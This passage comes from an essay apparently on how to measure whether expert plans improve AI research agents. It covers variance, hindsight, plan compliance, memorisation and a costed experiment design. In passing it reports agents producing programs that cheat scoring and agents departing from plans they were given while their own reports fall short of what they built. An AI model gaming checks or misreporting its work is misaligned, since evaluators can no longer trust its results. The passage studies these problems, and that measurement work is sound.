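The agent working on tables tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, and spent most of its remaining time supporting that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. But he also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tested don't work. The agent may therefore have been right to drop them, and its mistake was to stop looking for others.

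Better feedback didn't solve the problem. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as similarly important. They also relied too heavily on an outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the others.

To check whether the model or scaffold had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This agent tested its ideas on a dataset with real changes, which was better than the artificial changes Opus 4.8 had mostly used. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways. It also misjudged its budget in the opposite direction. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days and left only a few hundred dollars of it for writing the paper.

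### Limits of the shadow evaluations

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. No human did the task under the same conditions. The original authors had months and far more computing power, so it isn't clear what a skilled researcher would have produced in six days.

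The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and each restart lost some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered, because the two papers were similarly poor. The Codex run, which didn't depend on OpenClaw, is better evidence that they didn't matter. The team couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted the logs.

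The co-authors disagree about why the agents failed. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see faulty reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent can't abandon its first conclusion. An agent that has run out of ideas needs a new one from an expert partway through the run, whereas an agent that is locked in might recover if simply told to start again. Kirgis and colleagues gave no hints at any stage, so their results can't show which remedy would have helped.

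## Other explanations for a large or small rise, and how to test them

Besides leakage and the effect of receiving any hint, five problems can distort the rise. The expert's plan may have been chosen because it worked, scores vary by chance, agents don't always follow the plan, some models have already learned it, and the time limit may suit one plan better than another.

### Plans chosen because they worked

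In ResearchGym, InnovatorBench and InnovationEval, the hint was the method of a successful paper, without anything the researchers had tried and dropped. Suppose one in five expert plans is sound, one in ten agent plans is sound, and the agent implements half of all sound plans correctly. The agent then succeeds in 5% of runs unaided, 10% with an expert's plan picked at random, and 50% with a plan known to work. Of the 45-point rise from 5% to 50%, only five points come from the expert's judgement, and the other 40 come from knowing how the experiments turned out.

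Hindsight doesn't spoil the calculation of *d* and *e*, because the 50% is still a fair estimate of *e*. But it does change what a low *d* means, because experts find a winning plan partly by implementing the losing ones. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks research ideas and passes them to a coding agent. It shows that if *G* out of *K* possible directions are good, trying (*K*/*G*) × ln(1/*δ*) different ones is enough to find a good one with probability 1 − *δ*. When one direction in five is good, 12 attempts give at least a 90% chance, provided the agent implements each one faithfully. An agent that can make that many attempts needs the hint less.

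To control for hindsight, researchers can have experts write plans before anyone runs the experiments, and then count every plan, including those that fail. Si and colleagues tested human ideas that met this condition, and also registered their hypotheses in advance. But people, not agents, implemented those ideas.

TasteVal comes closer, because an agent carried out the experts' untested ideas. However, Jaffe and Sherburn used the best of about three human attempts per task as the baseline. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, so the baseline still includes some hindsight. No published study seems to have given agents a full set of untested expert plans.

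Hindsight can also inflate the reference score, because a published result comes from one program, which may be the best of several. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured this with short descriptions of methods for classifying tables of data. The researchers had a DeepSeek model implement each description many times, kept the program that scored best on one part of the data, and compared it on another part with 12 fresh implementations of the same description. In two set-ups, the selected programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 percentage points, and the fresh ones by 0.10 and 0.35.

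An agent can implement a published method correctly and still miss the published score, and a researcher would wrongly blame its coding. The effect was close to zero on the typical task, and a few tasks accounted for most of the average. Researchers can avoid the problem by taking the reference score from several fresh implementations.

### Chance differences between runs

On ResearchGym, unaided runs of the same task had a standard deviation of about 0.39, pooled over the five tasks. The number of runs needed in each arm (hinted or unaided) depends on this spread, *σ*, and on the smallest rise worth detecting, *Δ*:

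*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *Δ*²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real rise at 80%. For a rise of 0.14, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.152 / 0.0196, or about 122 runs per arm, while most studies use between one and three.

With one hinted run per task, ResearchGym's average rise of 0.139 has a standard error of about 0.20, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.26 to a rise of 0.53. Chance can push a result in either direction, but results that stand out in small experiments overstate the true effect. With three runs per arm on one task, a difference would have to exceed 0.62 to be statistically significant, which is over four times the rise the researchers were looking for.

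Coding agents' scores also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each agent on the whole benchmark ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness from its choice of words, didn't help. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula gives nine passes through the benchmark per arm to detect a two-point gain and 36 to detect a one-point gain. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a model upgrade on a single task takes about 21 runs of each model, and telling rival agents apart takes 39 to 113.

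Retraining the same program several times doesn't capture most of this variation. In the study by Ning and colleagues, 69% to 83% of programs scored exactly the same with three random starting points, while separate implementations of one description differed by about one point. So each repeat should be a new run in which the agent writes the code again.

Running both arms on the same tasks also reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose the standard deviation of average scores across tasks is 0.3. Each arm would need about 194 runs if the hinted and unaided runs used different tasks, but 122 would be enough if they used the same tasks and the hint helped equally on all of them.

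In practice, a hint helps more on some tasks than on others. If the rise varies between tasks with standard deviation *τ* and each arm has *m* runs per task, the number of tasks needed is:

*T* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*τ*² + 2*σ*²/*m*) / *Δ*²

The table shows the result for *τ* = 0.2, with the same *σ* and *Δ* as before.

| Runs per task in each arm | Tasks needed | Total runs in each arm |
|---|---|---|
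| 1 | 138 | 138 |
| 3 | 57 | 171 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 28 | 280 |

Adding tasks is the most efficient use of runs, but good research tasks are hard to make. Even with unlimited repeats of each task, 16 tasks would still be needed. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports a similar limit in an experiment where models revised their own scaffolds for playing puzzle games. With 27 before-and-after pairs, the experiment could detect a change as small as about 6.4 points, and unlimited repeats would have lowered that only to 5.9.

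Large enough experiments are possible. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) reports 11,000 runs of Kaggle tasks, which used 264,000 GPU hours. In a separate controlled experiment, with ten runs of each of 22 tasks, the researchers told agents to make their first few ideas similar. The share of runs that earned a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one scaffold and 8.4 in another.

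### Plans the agent doesn't follow

Audran-Reiss and colleagues also checked that their instruction had worked. The agents considered no more than two kinds of model on 70% of tasks, up from 40%. Experiments with hints need a similar check, because an agent can receive one plan and implement another. If it ignores a good plan and does no better than before, the measured rise is smaller and the agent looks like a weak coder.

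For this purpose, AIM has a Solution Auditor, a language model that compares each program with the task and the assigned idea. It looks for trivial solutions, programs that solve a different problem, programs that cheat the scoring, and programs that don't match the idea. AIM discards results with any of the first three faults. If the only fault is a mismatch, the auditor rewrites the idea to describe what the code does, so that AIM attributes the result to the right method in later decisions.

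One mismatch occurred on Flash Attention, a task to speed up a calculation that language models use. The plan was to use the standard exponential function, on the theory that a custom approximation would compete with other steps for the processor. The agent's code used a custom approximation anyway. Without the correction, AIM would have recorded a good score as evidence for the standard function, which the agent had never tested.

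When Choi and colleagues removed the auditor, the score on Flash Attention fell from 90.5% to 87.6%. This drop doesn't isolate the harm from mismatches, because the version without the auditor also learned from trivial and cheating solutions. Chance may also explain part of the drop, since some other reduced versions of AIM had error margins of almost three points on this task.

In an experiment with hints, the experimenter should keep the original plan and record whether the code matches it. AIM's remedy of rewriting the plan to fit the code would hide that the agent hadn't followed the hint.

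How often agents comply depends heavily on the instruction. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions that software developers had left for coding agents, and found average compliance of 59.8%. Agents followed many of the instructions every time and many others never. Ning and colleagues found much higher compliance in their main experiment, which used short, precise descriptions. A language model judged whether each program was faithful to its description, without seeing the program's score. Two separate judgements both found the program faithful in 97% of cases in one set-up and 99% in the other. The researchers also tested the judge on programs paired with the wrong description, and it caught every mismatch.

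*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) measured how closely agents followed a plan for fixing software bugs: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a fix and test it. The compliance score is the cube root of the product of three numbers: the share of steps the agent takes, the share in the right order, and a number that falls if the agent takes kinds of step outside the plan. An agent that only finds the code and writes the fix scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for staying within the plan, or 0.63 overall. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates, while leaving a useful step out of the plan often did more harm than giving no plan.

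This score shows whether an agent took the right kinds of step, but a judge has to read the code to see whether it built the intended method. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) has a suitable scale, from 0 for ignoring the plan to 3 for following it almost completely. The judge's instructions are to disregard the plan's quality and the final result. The agent's own report isn't enough evidence of what it built. *ScientistTwo* (2026), a system that writes research papers, corrects a paper's method section after comparing it with the code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a tool that also runs the code to check a paper's claims.

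Dropping the runs that didn't follow the plan can bias the result. GPT-5 mini tended to follow the plan more closely on bugs it failed to fix, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Liu and colleagues explain that the model skipped steps on easy bugs. Keeping only the runs that followed the plan would have left a harder set of tasks.

A better method is to calculate the rise from all runs, then divide it by the increase in the share of runs that used the planned method. Suppose 70% of hinted runs and 10% of unaided runs use it, and the rise is 0.14. The estimated benefit of using the method is then 0.14 / 0.6, or about 0.23. This assumes that the hint affects the score only by getting the agent to use the method, so the estimate will be wrong if reading the plan helps or distracts agents that don't follow it.

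### Models that already know the method

A model that has memorised the paper, as GPT-6 Astra apparently had with SDPO, gains less from the hint. An agent with *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5 on unfamiliar tasks succeeds in 10% of runs unaided and 50% with a sound plan. If it has memorised the right method for half the tasks, its unaided rate is 30%, and the rise shrinks from 40 points to 20. The two-probability model would then give *d* = 0.6, above *e*, so coding would look like the bigger limitation even though planning still is on unfamiliar tasks.

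Memorisation can also raise the hinted score if the model remembers settings that the hint leaves out. In that case, the experimenter would overestimate *e*.

It is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it has memorised an answer. Liu and colleagues found bugs that agents fixed without a plan but not with one. In the cases they examined, the plan led the agent to write a faulty test, while the agent without a plan skipped the test and wrote the right fix. The researchers suspect that the agent had memorised the fix, but it may have understood the bug. Average compliance with plans was 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro, whose problems are less likely to be in the models' training data. Those problems are also harder, which could also explain the lower compliance.

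The most reliable control is to use work that no model could have had access to, like TasteVal's secret tasks or the unpublished papers of Kirgis and colleagues. An easier check is to ask the model, without tools, which method solved the problem. Researchers can then separately analyse the tasks where it names the right method, although a model may use knowledge that doesn't appear in its answer.

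### Plans that don't fit the time limit

Suppose the time limit is 12 hours, and an agent needs six hours to carry out its own plan but 15 to carry out the expert's. The hinted run fails, and the agent looks like a poor coder, though it would have succeeded with three more hours. A short limit can also make the rise larger than it would be under a longer one, if the unaided agent spends most of its time looking for an idea and the hint saves that time.

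To separate these effects, researchers should run both arms under at least two limits and tell the agents the limit at the start. ResearchGym extended only the unaided runs, and the extra time did not help. Newer agents may use extra time better. In TasteVal, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still improved after 30 of the 40 hours of computing time, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

The load on a computer can also affect the estimate of *e*. In the study by Ning and colleagues, 55 programs exceeded a five-minute limit, all on the same dataset. When the researchers ran fewer programs at once, 29 of the 55 finished with no change to their code. A faster machine could therefore have produced a higher estimate.

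### One experiment with all five controls

An experiment with 40 tasks could control for all five problems. Each task would come from a finished but unpublished paper whose authors agree to keep it private until the runs end. For each task, five experts who haven't seen the paper would write a plan without running any experiments. The agent would attempt each task five times in each of six arms.

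| Arm | What the agent receives | Computing time per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own plan | An instruction to write a plan before coding | 40 hours | 200 |
| Placebo | The same instruction and advice with no useful idea | 40 hours | 200 |
| Untested expert plan | One of the five experts' plans, a different one in each run | 40 hours | 200 |
| Proven plan | The paper's method | 40 hours | 200 |
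| Own plan, more time | An instruction to write a plan before coding | 80 hours | 200 |
| Proven plan, more time | The paper's method | 80 hours | 200 |

All the plans would have the same format and length, and the scaffold would repeat them during the run. Two judges would compare each program with its plan without knowing the program's arm or score, and people would check a tenth of the judges' decisions. Some programs would come with the wrong plan, to test the judges.

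The difference between the untested plans and the placebo measures the value of expert judgement, and the difference between the proven and untested plans measures the effect of hindsight. Comparing the proven plan with the agent's own plan gives the usual rise, and the last two arms show whether that rise changes with more time. With the spreads assumed earlier, the experiment could detect a rise of about 0.14, or a difference of about 0.18 between the rises at the two time limits.

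The cost estimate uses Jaffe and Sherburn's figures of $282 for a run of Claude Opus 5.5, $119 an hour for an expert, and 30 hours to build a task. It assumes that giving a run twice the time doubles its cost, that an expert needs eight hours to write a plan, and that checking a run takes two hours.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard runs | 800 × $282 | $225,600 |
| Longer runs | 400 × $564 | $225,600 |
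| Expert plans | 200 × 8 hours × $119 | $190,400 |
| Building the tasks | 40 × 30 hours × $119 | $142,800 |
| Human checks | 120 × 2 hours × $119 | $28,560 |
| Total | | $812,960 |

The runs would use up to 64,000 GPU hours, about a quarter of what Audran-Reiss and colleagues used. A version with ten tasks would cost about $200,000 but could only detect a rise of 0.28 or more. Researchers should first run a small pilot, because the spread of 0.39 comes from 2025 agents that often produced no valid result. If newer agents varied half as much, fewer runs would be enough.

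The experiment would still lack expert coders to implement the agent's plans, which a full two-by-two design requires. Si and colleagues' participants needed 103 hours per project, so at $119 an hour, adding one such project per task would cost about $490,000.
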